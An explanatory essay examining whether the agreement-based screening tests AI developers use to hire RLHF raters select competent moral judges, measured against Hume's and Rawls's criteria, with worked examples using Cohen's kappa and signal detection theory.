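# Screening and qualification tests for AI raters, and whether they find competent moral judges

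## What makes a competent moral judge, and why AI developers need one

A rater is a person paid to judge or write the outputs of an AI model. Typically, the rater reads two or more answers to the same prompt and marks which one is better, or which is more harmful. Developers of large language models, the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT, train the models on these choices, and many developers give applicants for rating work a screening test. Some of the questions raters answer are factual, but others are moral, such as whether an answer demeans somebody, whether a request is too dangerous to help with, or how far a user's wishes should outweigh a stranger's safety. A screening test for this moral part of the work selects moral judges, whether or not its designers think of it that way.

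The philosophers David Hume and John Rawls each gave criteria for a good judge that are specific enough to compare with a screening test. Hume's *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757) lists five marks of a true judge of art, and Rawls's *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951) lists four characteristics of a competent moral judge. Hume and Rawls differ over how rare such people are, but neither requires a judge to agree with an authority.

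### How a rater's choice becomes a model's behaviour

A language model is first trained to predict which words are likely to follow a piece of text. Coyne (2026) explains in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that a model with only this training tends to reproduce whatever its training text contains, including harmful and biased speech. The dominant remedy is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which in its simplest form has four steps. First, raters rank possible outputs by some criterion, such as harmfulness. Second, where several raters have ranked the same outputs, the developer combines their rankings, for instance by majority. Third, the developer uses the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, which can score any output, including those no rater has seen. Fourth, the developer uses reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that it produces high-scoring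 outputs more often. Some methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the rankings, but they still rely on the raters' judgement.

Through the reward model, a rater's judgments affect conversations with people the rater will never meet. A rater who tends to overlook condescension, for example, passes that tendency into the scores and then into those conversations.

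Raters' preferences can have a large effect on a model. OpenAI's 2022 study of InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, compared a model of 1.3 billion parameters trained on human feedback with GPT-3, which has 175 billion. According to *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, raters preferred the smaller model. This result shows that the method transmits preferences, but not that those preferences were good, because the models were again judged by what raters liked. The researchers also said that their raters did not represent everyone who would use the models or be affected by them.

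*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it matters who rates AI responses. The researchers asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate responses to a single pool of prompts about gender. Men rated the responses 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% higher for emotional awareness than White participants did. The researchers then trained seven models on ratings from different groups. Training on women's ratings produced models 3.4 percentage points better on toxicity than training on men's, and training on liberals' ratings produced models 5 points better on emotional awareness than training on conservatives'. These gaps were modest, and the handling of disagreement mattered more. When the researchers kept all the conflicting ratings in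 the data, toxicity fell about 53% further than it did under majority voting. People in the same group also disagreed with each other, with agreement coefficients between 0.33 and 0.44 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. Someone's group therefore doesn't reliably predict how that person will judge, so developers who care about the quality of the judging have to assess raters individually.

*The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) describes a simulated autonomous vehicle that researchers tried to train, through human feedback, to follow utilitarian principles, on which the right act is the one with the best overall outcome. The raters instead rewarded what looked heroic, and the vehicle learned to act that way. Accuracy recovered once the researchers removed the human feedback. Nothing suggests that the raters were careless. They had a coherent standard, which was wrong only if utilitarianism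 is right, and many philosophers would deny that it is. But the experiment shows that a quirk in raters' shared moral responses can pass unchanged through training into the system's behavior.

Mistakes are difficult to fix at a later stage. Yang (2025) found in *Reward Model Perspectives* that reward models fit the opinions of several demographic groups poorly and can systematically reward harmful stereotypes. Prompting the models to take a particular group's view fixed neither problem. Outsiders also have difficulty checking because, as of 2026, no developer of an open model has released its full human preference data together with the methods used to collect it, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

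The same textbook reports that many new projects avoid the trouble and expense of human data by using ratings from another AI model or a ready-made reward model. These ratings still depend on human judgment. In Constitutional AI, for example, a language model applies written principles to outputs. People choose the principles, and, as Coyne points out, the model learned how to apply them from the vast body of human text on which it trained. Leading laboratories also still use human raters. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, devotes a section of its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 to crowd workers.

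Whether a developer needs raters who are good moral judges depends on the raters' role. Coyne distinguishes three. Under extension, raters apply the developer's own views to cases it has no time to consider, so it should hire people likely to answer as it would. Under evidence, raters tell the developer something it does not know, such as whether an output is in fact harmful, so it should hire people with the knowledge or judgement to determine this. Under authority, raters have a right to decide because they represent the public, so the developer should choose them at random. InstructGPT's researchers described their aim in terms of extension: "we are aligning to our preferences". In a study from the same year, researchers at Anthropic mostly let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, which Coyne classes as evidence.

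Only the evidence role seems to call for moral competence, but Coyne notes an exception that probably covers many developers. A developer may want its models to avoid what is really harmful, not just what its staff currently think is harmful. Such a developer should choose raters for their ability to identify harm, even where they disagree with the staff. It therefore needs competent judges and a way to recognise them.

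### Hume's five marks

Hume takes the standard of taste to be the joint verdict of good judges, who have five qualities: delicacy, practice, comparison, freedom from prejudice and good sense. He needs a standard because a feeling refers to nothing beyond itself, so it seems that no feeling can be mistaken and that disputes about taste are pointless. Yet nobody takes seriously a reader who ranks John Ogilby, a minor poet, as equal to Milton.

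Hume explains delicacy with a story from *Don Quixote*. Sancho Panza boasts that judgement in wine runs in his family. Two of his kinsmen once gave their opinion of a large cask of supposedly excellent wine. One said it was good apart from a slight taste of leather, and the other said it was good apart from a taste of iron. Everyone laughed at them until somebody emptied the cask and found an old key on a leather thong at the bottom.

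The key found in the cask confirmed the kinsmen's judgments without relying on another taster's opinion. Before it was found, the bystanders had noticed neither flavour, and each kinsman had missed the one the other detected. Scoring the kinsmen by their agreement with the bystanders, or with each other, would have given both low marks. Hume says their taste would have been just as delicate if nobody had emptied the cask, only harder to prove to the bystanders, so the key is evidence of their ability rather than part of it.

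Hume uses the story to define delicacy. A person has it when their senses are fine enough to let nothing escape them and exact enough to perceive every ingredient in a mixture. He also concludes that "a good palate is not tried by strong flavours". Anyone can taste a strong flavour, so the test is a blend of small ingredients in which the taster must still pick out each part.

Criticism has nothing like the iron key in the barrel that proved Hume's wine tasters right, so he relies instead on general rules of art. People derive these rules from admired works and from noticing which qualities please or displease when they appear alone and in a high degree. To use a rule against a bad critic, Hume would state it, illustrate it with examples whose effect the critic admits to feeling, and then prove that it also applies to the present case, where the critic felt nothing. The critic must then conclude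 that the fault is his own. The procedure is neat because the evidence against the critic comes from his own responses. Its weakness is that it needs rules, and Hume never offers a clear example of one, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics*. Such rules also rest in the end on what people have generally enjoyed, so they are less independent of the people judging than the key was.

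Practice sharpens delicacy. Someone new to a kind of object has a confused impression of it and can say at most that the whole is good or bad. With experience, the same person perceives the merits and defects of each part and judges each accordingly. Hume also thinks a judge should go over a single work more than once and in different lights, because a first reading brings a "flutter or hurry of thought" and because some showy beauties please at first but soon pall. Comparison is close to practice but concerns the range of works a judge has seen. A person who has seen only coarse paintings will admire one for having some brightness and likeness, and will recognize how poor it is only after seeing better work.

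To be free from prejudice, Hume's critic must set aside friendship, enmity and private circumstances, and take up the position of the audience the work addresses, even if that audience belongs to another age or country. Good sense keeps prejudice in check. It also lets the critic see how the parts of a work fit together, follow its reasoning, and judge it by its purpose, such as persuasion for a speech or instruction for a history.

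Hume then asks where such critics can be found and how to distinguish them from pretenders. He answers that these are "questions of fact, not of sentiment". Whether a given person has good sense and a delicate imagination may be hard to settle, but people can settle it, if at all, with arguments and evidence, as they do other disputed facts. Some commentators accuse him of circular reasoning, in which the best art is whatever true judges endorse and true judges are those who endorse the best art. The five marks avoid this circularity, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, more recent critics answer that applying each mark requires a further evaluation, since somebody must decide whether a response is delicate enough or a comparison is the right one.

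Hume thought that even good judges sometimes disagree without either being at fault. A reader may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and perhaps Tacitus at fifty, and no standard ranks these preferences. His view therefore doesn't support treating every difference between two raters as a mistake by one of them.

### Extending an essay about art to morals

*Of the Standard of Taste* is about art, and Hume never says in it that his five marks identify good moral judges. The case for extending them to moral judges rests on his other writings. In Hume's philosophy, one capacity, taste, underlies both moral and aesthetic judgement; Kant was the first to separate the two firmly, in 1790. Both kinds of judge must set aside self-interest and take a steadier, general point of view that others can share. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*, Hume compares "moral beauty" with the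 beauty of the fine arts, where much reasoning has to come before the proper feeling and argument can often correct a false one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes all these points, and adds that for Hume the two responses feel different.

The extension is reasonable, but one mark, freedom from prejudice, does not carry over unchanged. Near the end of the essay, Hume says that a critic should make allowance for foreign customs, such as princesses fetching their own water, but not for foreign morals. Someone confident of a moral standard will rightly refuse to bend it to please a writer. So although freedom from prejudice requires a critic of oratory to adopt another audience's outlook, this requirement has a limit in ethics, and Hume does not say how a judge can tell a sound conviction from a local prejudice.

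Hume observes that writers of all nations praise justice and condemn cruelty, but he attributes part of this agreement to language, since calling something a virtue already praises it. Homer and the French author Fénelon both commend prudence, yet Homer's prudent Ulysses lies freely, while Fénelon's hero will run any risk to avoid a lie. Hume concludes that "the merit of delivering true general precepts in ethics is indeed very small". An applicant who agrees that models should be respectful and harmless has shown only that they understand those words, because differences in judgement appear in particular cases.

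### Rawls's four characteristics

Rawls asked whether ethics has a reasonable procedure for deciding which of several competing interests should prevail, and he modelled his answer on how scientists test theories against observations. The first step is to identify competent judges. The second is to collect their considered judgments, meaning the verdicts they give under conditions that favour getting things right. The third is to look for principles that would yield the same verdicts, case by case. Principles that pass this test are good candidates for reasonable ones. Because the method depends on the choice of judges, Rawls requires them to have four characteristics, each to a sufficient degree.

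The first requirement is intelligence, of the sort that intelligence tests measure. Rawls says a judge need only be normally intelligent, because he assumes that moral insight is not limited to brilliant people. The second is knowledge. A judge should know what an average intelligent person knows about the world and the usual consequences of common actions, as well as the particular facts of the case.

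Reasonableness, the third, comes with four tests:

- The person is willing to use the standards of inductive logic in deciding what to believe.
- Faced with a moral question, the person looks for reasons for and against each possible course.
- The person keeps an open mind, and will reconsider an opinion when discussion brings up new evidence or reasons.
- The person tries to know his or her own emotional, intellectual and moral leanings and to allow for them, neither ignoring bias nor giving in to it as inevitable.

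The last characteristic is sympathetic knowledge of the human interests whose conflicts make moral decisions necessary. Some of this knowledge comes from experiencing those interests first-hand, and the more of them a person has experienced, the better. Nobody can experience them all, so Rawls also looks for the ability to appraise an unfamiliar interest by imagination, without judging its worth by one's own preferences. For example, a rater with no religion who has to judge a joke about a pilgrimage would need to work out what the pilgrimage means to those who make it. Finally, the judge must be able and willing to set out all the conflicting interests together and give each the care he or she would give it if it were his or her own.

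Rawls admits that these tests are vague and will leave borderline cases. He defends them by arguing that they pick out a type of person we recognise in everyday life and want as an arbiter when our own interests are at stake.

Rawls insists, however, that the definition of a competent judge must not refer to what the judge says in particular cases or to the principles the judge holds. He means to argue that certain principles are reasonable partly because competent judges' verdicts fit them, and the argument would be circular if "competent" meant "applies those principles". He also writes that ideologies characteristically credit one race, class or "institutional group" with a monopoly of truth and justice, and define competence by features that have no known connection with coming to know anything. A company that counted anyone who shared its opinions as competent would come close to doing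 the same, though the rule against this is hard to follow in practice.

Rawls considers agreement only among people who have already qualified as competent judges on other grounds. A verdict counts as considered only if competent judges, by and large, give the same verdict on similar cases, because it is unreasonable to be confident of an answer when competent people disagree about it. Considered judgments must also meet other conditions, so even a competent person may give poor evidence in a bad setting. Several of these conditions fit paid rating poorly. The judge must not face punishment for deciding one way, or stand to gain by deciding the other. The case must involve a real conflict of interests, not a hypothetical one. And the verdict must not come from consciously and systematically applying ethical principles, which is roughly what a rater working from a rulebook does.

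Delphi is a well-known AI research system that predicts moral judgements about everyday situations. In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) present Rawls's 1951 paper as its foundation, but they describe their method as learning "from people at large", which omits Rawls's first step of deciding who counts as a competent judge. They trained Delphi on 1.7 million judgements, mainly from educated white crowdworkers in the United States, and its answers on new examples matched the crowdworkers' 92.8% of the time. They acknowledge that critics have questioned the competence of the judges in studies of this kind, and reply that such studies reliably describe patterns of human moral judgement. That may well be true, but it doesn't show that the judges are competent.

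Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, explain why more data of the same sort would not help. A model trained on such data assigns a probability, p(*j* | *s*), to each judgement *j* about a situation *s*, and training would normally minimise the sum of −log p(*j* | *s*) over all the examples. That sum is smallest when each probability matches the proportion of the people polled who gave that answer. At best, therefore, the model reproduces the judgements of that population at that time, including any bad ones.

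Hume and Rawls would give a developer different advice about recruiting raters. Hume thinks true judges are rare even in the most cultivated ages, so a developer who followed him should expect to reject most applicants. Rawls thinks the characteristics he requires are often found, at least to some degree, in people everywhere. He also requires first-hand knowledge of other people's interests, which Hume does not. But a person could weigh every interest with perfect fairness, as Rawls asks, and still fail to notice that one of them was at stake, because they lacked what Hume calls delicacy.

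The table restates both accounts as properties that a test could look for. None of them depends on the candidate reaching a favoured verdict. Delicacy comes closest to requiring a known answer, because the tester must know in advance which small ingredient is in the mixture.

| Property | Account | What a test could look for |
|---|---|---|
| Delicacy | Hume | Notices a slight but morally relevant detail among many others |
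| Practice | Hume | Draws finer distinctions after experience of similar cases; looks again before deciding |
| Comparison | Hume | Knows a wide range of better and worse examples and can place a new one among them |
| Freedom from prejudice | Hume; Rawls, under reasonableness | Judges alike when the parties change places; can name his or her own leanings |
| Good sense | Hume | Follows the reasoning of a whole text and judges it by its purpose |
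| Normal intelligence | Rawls | Reaches an ordinary level of general reasoning, with no credit for more |
| Knowledge | Rawls | Knows common facts and consequences; learns the facts of the case before answering |
| Reasonableness | Rawls | Gives reasons on both sides; reconsiders when new evidence appears |
| Sympathetic knowledge | Rawls | Describes what is at stake for each party in terms that the party would accept |

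## How candidates are scored against the developer's own answers

Many screening tests for raters score how often a candidate gives the same answer as the developer, a criterion that is on neither Hume's list nor Rawls's. OpenAI and Meta described such tests in 2022 and 2023, and smaller projects still use them.

### The steps of an agreement test

The developer picks a set of items, typically prompts with one or more model outputs, and its staff answer them to make an answer key. Candidates then answer the same items without seeing the key. Each candidate's agreement score is the fraction of items on which their answer matches the key, and the developer admits the candidates who reach a cutoff.

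Suppose a test has 20 outputs, of which the staff have marked 4 harmful and 16 harmless. One candidate flags 3 of the outputs marked harmful and 1 marked harmless. This candidate matches the key on 18 items and scores 90%. A second candidate marks everything harmless without reading it, matches the key on 16 items, and scores 80%, which is a common cutoff.

Some developers correct for this with a statistic called Cohen's kappa. It compares the share of answers that match, p_o, with the share that would match by chance, p_e, given how often the candidate and the key use each answer:

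κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Complete agreement gives a kappa of 1. The candidate who marked everything harmless matched the staff on 80% of items, the same rate expected by chance, so kappa is 0. The first candidate flagged 4 of the 20 outputs, the same number as the staff, so p_e is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.68. Kappa is then 0.22 divided by 0.32, or about 0.69.

Rankings also need a rule for partial agreement. If the key orders four outputs A, B, C, D and a candidate orders them A, C, B, D, the developer could count the whole item as a miss or score each pair of outputs separately. Four outputs make six pairs (K outputs make K(K − 1)/2), and the candidate agrees with the key on five of them, or 83%. Similarly, for ratings on a five-point scale, the developer must decide whether a 4 matches a 5. Published descriptions rarely state which rule the developer used, so the cutoffs of different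 tests are hard to compare.

Luck also has a large effect on short tests. If a test has ten items with two possible answers each, and passing requires matching the developer's answers on at least eight, a candidate who guesses has about a 5% chance of passing. A candidate who would agree with the developer on 75% of such items in the long run has about a 53% chance of passing, and one who would agree on 85% has about an 18% chance of failing.

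### The tests for InstructGPT and Llama 2

Few developers since 2022 have described a screening test for raters in as much detail as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. OpenAI wanted people who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups and good at identifying potentially harmful outputs. It scored two parts of the test by how well candidates' answers agreed with those of its own researchers.

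In one part, candidates flagged sensitive text in a set of prompts and outputs that the researchers had already labelled. The researchers counted as sensitive "anything that could elicit strong negative feelings", including toxic, sexual, violent, judgemental and political text. A fair-minded essay on abortion could be sensitive in this sense without being harmful. Candidates who matched the researchers' labels therefore showed that they could recognise sensitive text, but they did not necessarily have to decide whether any of it was wrong.

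In the other part, candidates ranked several outputs for the same prompt by overall quality. The prompts came from OpenAI's customers. Among the prompts used to train the reward model, about 7% had sensitive content and about 1% asked for a moral judgement. If the test items were similar, this score mostly reflected agreement about matters such as clarity, accuracy and following instructions.

The cutoff was 75% on each part, but the researchers also considered a writing exercise and the candidates' own account of which groups they could judge for. Because this last criterion was subjective, the researchers say they made the final choice "subjectively", using anonymised results. A candidate slightly below 75% could presumably still get in.

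Some of OpenAI's own staff might have struggled to reach the 75% cutoff. Ouyang and colleagues cite an earlier study in which researchers judging text summaries agreed with each other 73% of the time, give or take 4 points. Judging summaries is a different task, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the cutoff was about as high as the rate at which researchers agree with each other.

The answer OpenAI wanted also depended on the stage of the project. Raters had to prioritize helpfulness to the user when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. A detailed answer to a risky question might therefore rank above a cautious one during labelling and below it in the final evaluations. A rater who ranked them the same way both times, because they had a settled view about the risk, would have been wrong once by OpenAI's standard.

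The raters often came from different countries than the researchers, too. Of the raters who answered a survey about their background, 22% were Filipino, 22% were Bangladeshi and 17% were American. All of them had qualified partly by agreeing with the researchers about what is offensive or political, although views on this vary a good deal between countries.

Meta gave candidates for work on Llama 2 four tests, and Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *LLAMA 2*, list the pass marks. The first test covered grammar, reading comprehension and writing style, and the last was a writing exercise. The second and third scored agreement:

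- The second test had 42 questions on sensitive topics and on ranking answers, including two pieces of writing that Meta's staff marked by hand. Candidates had to agree with Meta's criteria on 80% of the answers. That comes to 32 or 34 matches, depending on whether the two pieces of writing count among the 42.
- The third test had 31 questions in which candidates graded and ranked answers. Meta first collected responses from several members of its team. Candidates passed if they agreed with the team on more than 26 questions, which means at least 87%.

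The report on Llama 2 calls the standard "our criteria" in the second test and "our preferences" in the third. Candidates could prepare for questions about Meta's criteria by studying its guidelines, but preferences are harder to learn from a document. Touvron and colleagues do not explain what they did when team members gave different answers to the same question. If they took the majority's answer, a candidate lost the mark for agreeing with a minority of Meta's own team.

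Some of the people who compared outputs for Llama 2 may not have taken these tests. In *Decoding Alignment*, a survey of developers' public documents, Chalkidis (2025) interprets them as tests for people who wrote example answers, and considers it unknown whether raters who compared outputs also took them. Meta's description suggests that the tests covered both groups. Meta introduces them as a way to choose people for its "different data collection tasks", and both agreement tests involved ranking, which is what raters do when they compare outputs.

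### Whose answers go into the key

Many data labelling tasks have uncontroversial answers, such as whether a photograph shows a cat. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out that preference data usually has no "true label", since different raters may legitimately prefer different outputs. An answer key for such data can therefore only record somebody's judgement.

In the tests for InstructGPT and Llama 2, the answer key recorded the judgement of the developer's staff. Coyne argues that testing raters against labels the designers supplied is a clear sign that the designers are using the raters as an extension of their own views. He contrasts this with checking how well raters agree with one another, which also suits a developer who wants evidence about a matter of fact. Neither check suits a developer who wants to learn the range of opinion in a population, because disagreement is part of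 what they want to measure.

Later projects have often taken the answer key from experts. PLLuM is a family of Polish language models that six research institutions built with government funding. About 40% of its raters were the project's own researchers and trained specialists, and the project selected the rest from 70 outside applicants (Kocoń, Piasecki and colleagues, 2025, *PLLuM*). Applicants rated model answers from 1 to 5 on factual correctness, safety, fairness and language. They also corrected flawed answers, wrote better ones, and gave short reasons for low ratings and corrections. The project compared their ratings with gold labels, but it also considered how clear their reasons were and how well they knew the subject.

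All the PLLuM raters, including the project's own staff, then went through a calibration phase. They rated and ranked 100 items that experts had already labeled, received individual reports on their errors, and discussed hard cases in groups. Only those whose agreement with the expert labels reached the project's thresholds could go on to real work. Kocoń and colleagues do not give the thresholds. Raters learned where they had disagreed with the experts before the project decided whether they qualified, so a high score at the end could mean that a rater had judged well from the start or had learned what the experts wanted.

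PLLuM sent prompts on controversial, toxic or adversarial topics only to raters from NASK, one of the project's six institutions, who had extra training in ethical annotation. Outside raters handled neutral prompts, such as factual questions and administrative queries. The project divided the work this way partly to protect people from distressing material. As a result, the applicants who passed its recruitment test never judged the prompts for which moral competence would have mattered most.

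Four recent projects differ in what their raters judge and in who supplied the answer key. *HPSv3* (2025) collected preferences between pairs of images. *MENLO* (2025) measured whether model answers read as if a native speaker wrote them. *SafeTutors* (2026) is a benchmark of the risks AI tutors pose to students, and *D2VBench* (2026) is a benchmark of everyday dilemmas in which values conflict.

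| Source | What raters judge | Whose answers form the key | Needed to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| *HPSv3* | Which of two images is better | 20 professional artists | 16 matches on 20 pairs |
| *MENLO* | Tone, fluency and local accuracy | The project's researchers | 80%, with retraining for those below |
| *SafeTutors* | Whether a tutoring exchange poses a given risk | Not stated | 8 matches on 10 items (for raters at PhD level) |
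| *D2VBench* | Dilemmas between values | Experts | Kappa of 0.75 on 50 items |

The test for *HPSv3* is the closest of these to Hume's idea of a standard. The researchers deferred to professional artists for the answer key, so a candidate who passed had agreed with people who have long practice in the art. The artists reached only 80% agreement on the 600 pairs from which the test items were drawn, so a candidate had to match the key on 80% of the items. Being professionals does not settle whether the artists were true judges in Hume's sense.

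*MENLO* covers 47 languages, but its practice tests used English examples, presumably because the researchers could not have written a reliable answer key in every language. A rater hired to judge whether replies in another language had the right tone would therefore have qualified by judging replies in English. Raters from an outside vendor also had to pass the vendor's own quiz on whether they understood the guidelines.

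*SafeTutors* is unusual in publishing its pass rates. Its three PhD-level raters all passed on the first attempt. Of the 33 crowdworkers, who took a simplified version with broader risk categories, 24 passed. The test had only ten items, so some crowdworkers will have passed or failed by luck.

The selection for *D2VBench* comes closest to an explicit search for moral judges. Raters needed a master's degree, preferably in language technology or a related field, and 85 marks out of 100 on a closed-book theory test. They also had to be familiar with diverse value systems and have "no obvious value biases". The procedure examined their judgement by comparing their labels with experts' labels, a check they had to pass once to be selected and again after training. This comparison can't distinguish a biased candidate from one who weighs the values differently for good reasons, because both would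 disagree with the experts.

### Choosing raters without a key

In the same year that OpenAI published its test, Anthropic chose its raters differently, without filtering them by how often their choices agreed with anyone else's. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), crowdworkers held conversations with a model. At each turn, they saw two possible replies and chose the more helpful one or, when they were trying to provoke bad behaviour, the more harmful one.

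Anthropic's researchers selected workers for good conversation instead. They first invited US-based workers with a "master" qualification on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. They then assessed the roughly 20 most prolific workers, who had produced about 80% of the data, mainly by how sophisticated and varied their dialogues were, and kept working with those who did well. They later hired others through Upwork after similarly light vetting, and banned a few people whose work was very poor.

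The researchers took this approach partly because they found it easier to spot-check someone's writing than the quality of their choices, and partly because they conjectured that people who write well and hold interesting discussions with an AI also tend to be better judges of what is helpful and harmless. They also hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be as useful as a smaller set of carefully checked data.

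Anthropic's researchers checked their agreement with the crowdworkers only afterwards, on about 320 comparisons. On average, the two groups agreed about 63% of the time, which the researchers called poor compared with similar projects. Two people choosing at random between two replies would agree 50% of the time, so 63% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.26. The largest preference model, Anthropic's term for a reward model, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, although it had learned from the crowdworkers' choices.

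The 63% average should be interpreted cautiously. The researchers suspected that the 320 comparisons were unrepresentative, because their preference model was also several points less accurate on them than on the full test set. The pool of crowdworkers also changed during the project, and its quality probably improved. But some of the disagreement was probably simple error. The researchers did not expect crowdworkers to check facts, and found that crowdworkers often preferred replies with broken web links. The average does not separate such errors from disagreements over whether a reply is cruel, for example, which might be much better evidence about a rater's moral judgement.

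The conjecture about good writers was never tested directly. Low agreement with the researchers does not refute it, since a crowdworker may have been right where a researcher was wrong. The conjecture is about the crowdworkers' abilities and does not depend on the verdicts they reach, which is what Rawls requires of a definition of competence. But he would also want a known connection between the ability and good judgement, and a fluent or entertaining writer can be a poor judge of what hurts other people.

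Other projects also did without a developer's key. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which aimed to collect varied preferences, removed raters for failing attention tests or repeatedly giving poor written reasons. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) filtered ratings by agreement after collecting them. Three to five raters compared each pair of responses, and the project kept the three ratings closest to one another. If even these were far apart, it dropped the item, on the grounds that the task was too subjective or that raters had missed something important. This method doesn't require staff to write a key, but it usually discards the rating of someone who alone notices a problem.

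### What developers have stopped disclosing

The tests for InstructGPT and Llama 2 may not resemble what OpenAI and Meta do now. Chalkidis examined the public documents for six model families from five companies (OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen). For each family, he graded how much the documents disclosed on ten questions, including how the developer hired, selected and prepared its raters, from 0 (no information) to 4 (complete information). Only the early documents for GPT, Claude and Llama gave detailed information. For later releases, the companies disclosed much less about the whole process, or nothing.

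Disclosure about how raters are selected fell steeply. Chalkidis found nothing new on this from OpenAI after InstructGPT or from Meta after Llama 2. For Claude 3 and Claude 4, Anthropic said it works with platforms that engage and manage data workers, and listed the kinds of task these workers do. For Gemini, Google said it considers rater diversity for some projects and follows its own best practices, but gave no details of screening or training. Chalkidis found no information on rater selection for Gemma or Qwen.

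The grades are one person's reading of public documents. They cover releases only up to 2025, so they leave out the section on crowd workers in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5. But the main finding does not depend on fine distinctions between grades, because for most recent models in the survey there was nothing about screening to grade.

Chalkidis thinks three causes explain the decline better than commercial secrecy does, though he does not rule secrecy out. Companies now devote their reports to new abilities, such as reasoning and tool use. They may have little new to report about human feedback. And they increasingly train on model-generated data, including models' judgements of other models' outputs. If this last cause were the main one, the companies' silence would partly reflect a smaller role for raters. But Chalkidis notes that journalists have reported since 2023 on large-scale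 outsourcing of rating work, much of it to poorer countries, and that the companies' documents do not acknowledge it. He calls this "labor obfuscation", meaning that the companies hide how much their models depend on human work.

Academic researchers disclose more than companies, but they too tend to omit information readers need to assess the raters. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract details of 2,667 rating and labelling tasks from 1,603 papers on language technology published between 2018 and 2025. The papers often stated how raters were recruited and what expertise they had, but often omitted how they were trained, how disagreements were settled and how far the raters agreed. Reporting improved over the period but remained uneven. The extraction was imperfect, though the model matched the study team's agreed reading about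 as well as two human readers matched each other. Most major papers on training with human feedback also give no figures for rater agreement in their methods sections, according to *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (2026), which cites an earlier review.

Even in their early reports, neither OpenAI nor Meta stated how many candidates failed its agreement tests, or on which items. Without this information, an outsider can't tell whether rejected candidates were careless, misunderstood the instructions, or considered the outputs carefully and reached a different moral view from the developer's.

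## What an agreement score can and cannot show

Candidates can disagree with a developer's answer key for two reasons. Some have poor discrimination, meaning they can't reliably tell more harmful outputs from less harmful ones. Others can tell them apart but have a different threshold from the developer's, meaning they start to call outputs harmful at a different degree of harm. An agreement score counts both kinds of disagreement alike, so a candidate with excellent discrimination can fail a test that someone with poorer discrimination passes.

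### Discrimination and threshold

The distinction comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed in the 1940s and 1950s. Researchers have since used it to study radar operators, medical diagnosis and child welfare decisions. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) applies it to people who check whether online posts break a platform's rules. While reading a post, a labeler builds up evidence, called the signal, that the post breaks the rules. The labeler reports the post if the signal exceeds their own threshold. Two labelers with different thresholds will therefore disagree about some posts even if they perceive the same signals.

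Discrimination and threshold can both be estimated from two proportions. The hit rate, H, is the share of harmful items that a rater flags. The false alarm rate, F, is the share of harmless items that the rater flags by mistake. If the signals follow bell curves of equal width, discrimination is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

and the threshold, also called the criterion, is

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. A rater who can't tell harmful items from harmless ones has a d′ of 0. A positive c means that the rater demands a lot of evidence before flagging anything, and a negative c means that the rater flags readily.

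*FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of how an AI model judges the safety of damaged buildings, notes that if a test contains many dangerous cases, a judge who flags readily can score higher on accuracy while being no better, or even worse, at telling dangerous cases from safe ones. The same is true of agreement scores, which measure accuracy against the developer's answers instead of the truth.

### A good judge who fails and a worse one who passes

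Suppose a test has 100 items, 20 at each of five levels of harm, and the developer flags levels 3 to 5. Candidate A ranks every item correctly but flags only level 5. Candidate B uses the developer's threshold but often makes mistakes.

| Level of harm | Developer's answer | A's matches (of 20) | B's matches (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless | 20 | 16 |
| 2 | Harmless | 20 | 16 |
| 3 | Harmful | 0 | 14 |
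| 4 | Harmful | 0 | 17 |
| 5 | Harmful | 20 | 17 |
| Total | | 60 | 80 |

With a cutoff of 75%, A fails and B passes, even though B missed three of the twenty worst outputs and flagged eight harmless ones, and A did neither. Somebody who flagged all 100 items without reading them would have scored 60%, the same as A. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, gives that person 0 and A 0.29, but A is still far behind B, at 0.59.

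The result also depends on which items the developer chose. If the test had 30 items each at levels 1, 2 and 5, and only five each at levels 3 and 4, A would score 90% and B about 81%, although neither had changed. Real disagreements cluster towards the upper part of the scale. *PluriHarms* (2026) asked people to rate prompts for harm from 0 to 100, and their ratings varied more for prompts of intermediate to high harm. A developer who fills a test with borderline items, perhaps because they seem the most demanding, will get scores that depend heavily on where each candidate sets the cutoff.

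B is the better choice for a developer who needs yes/no labels right away and has no time to train raters. Majority voting would also cancel out some of B's errors. If three raters like B judged every item independently, their majority verdict would match the developer's on about 89% of items, while three raters like A would still match on 60%. But the developer could probably correct A with one instruction and a few examples of level 3, whereas similar instruction would not teach B to order the items as well as A does.

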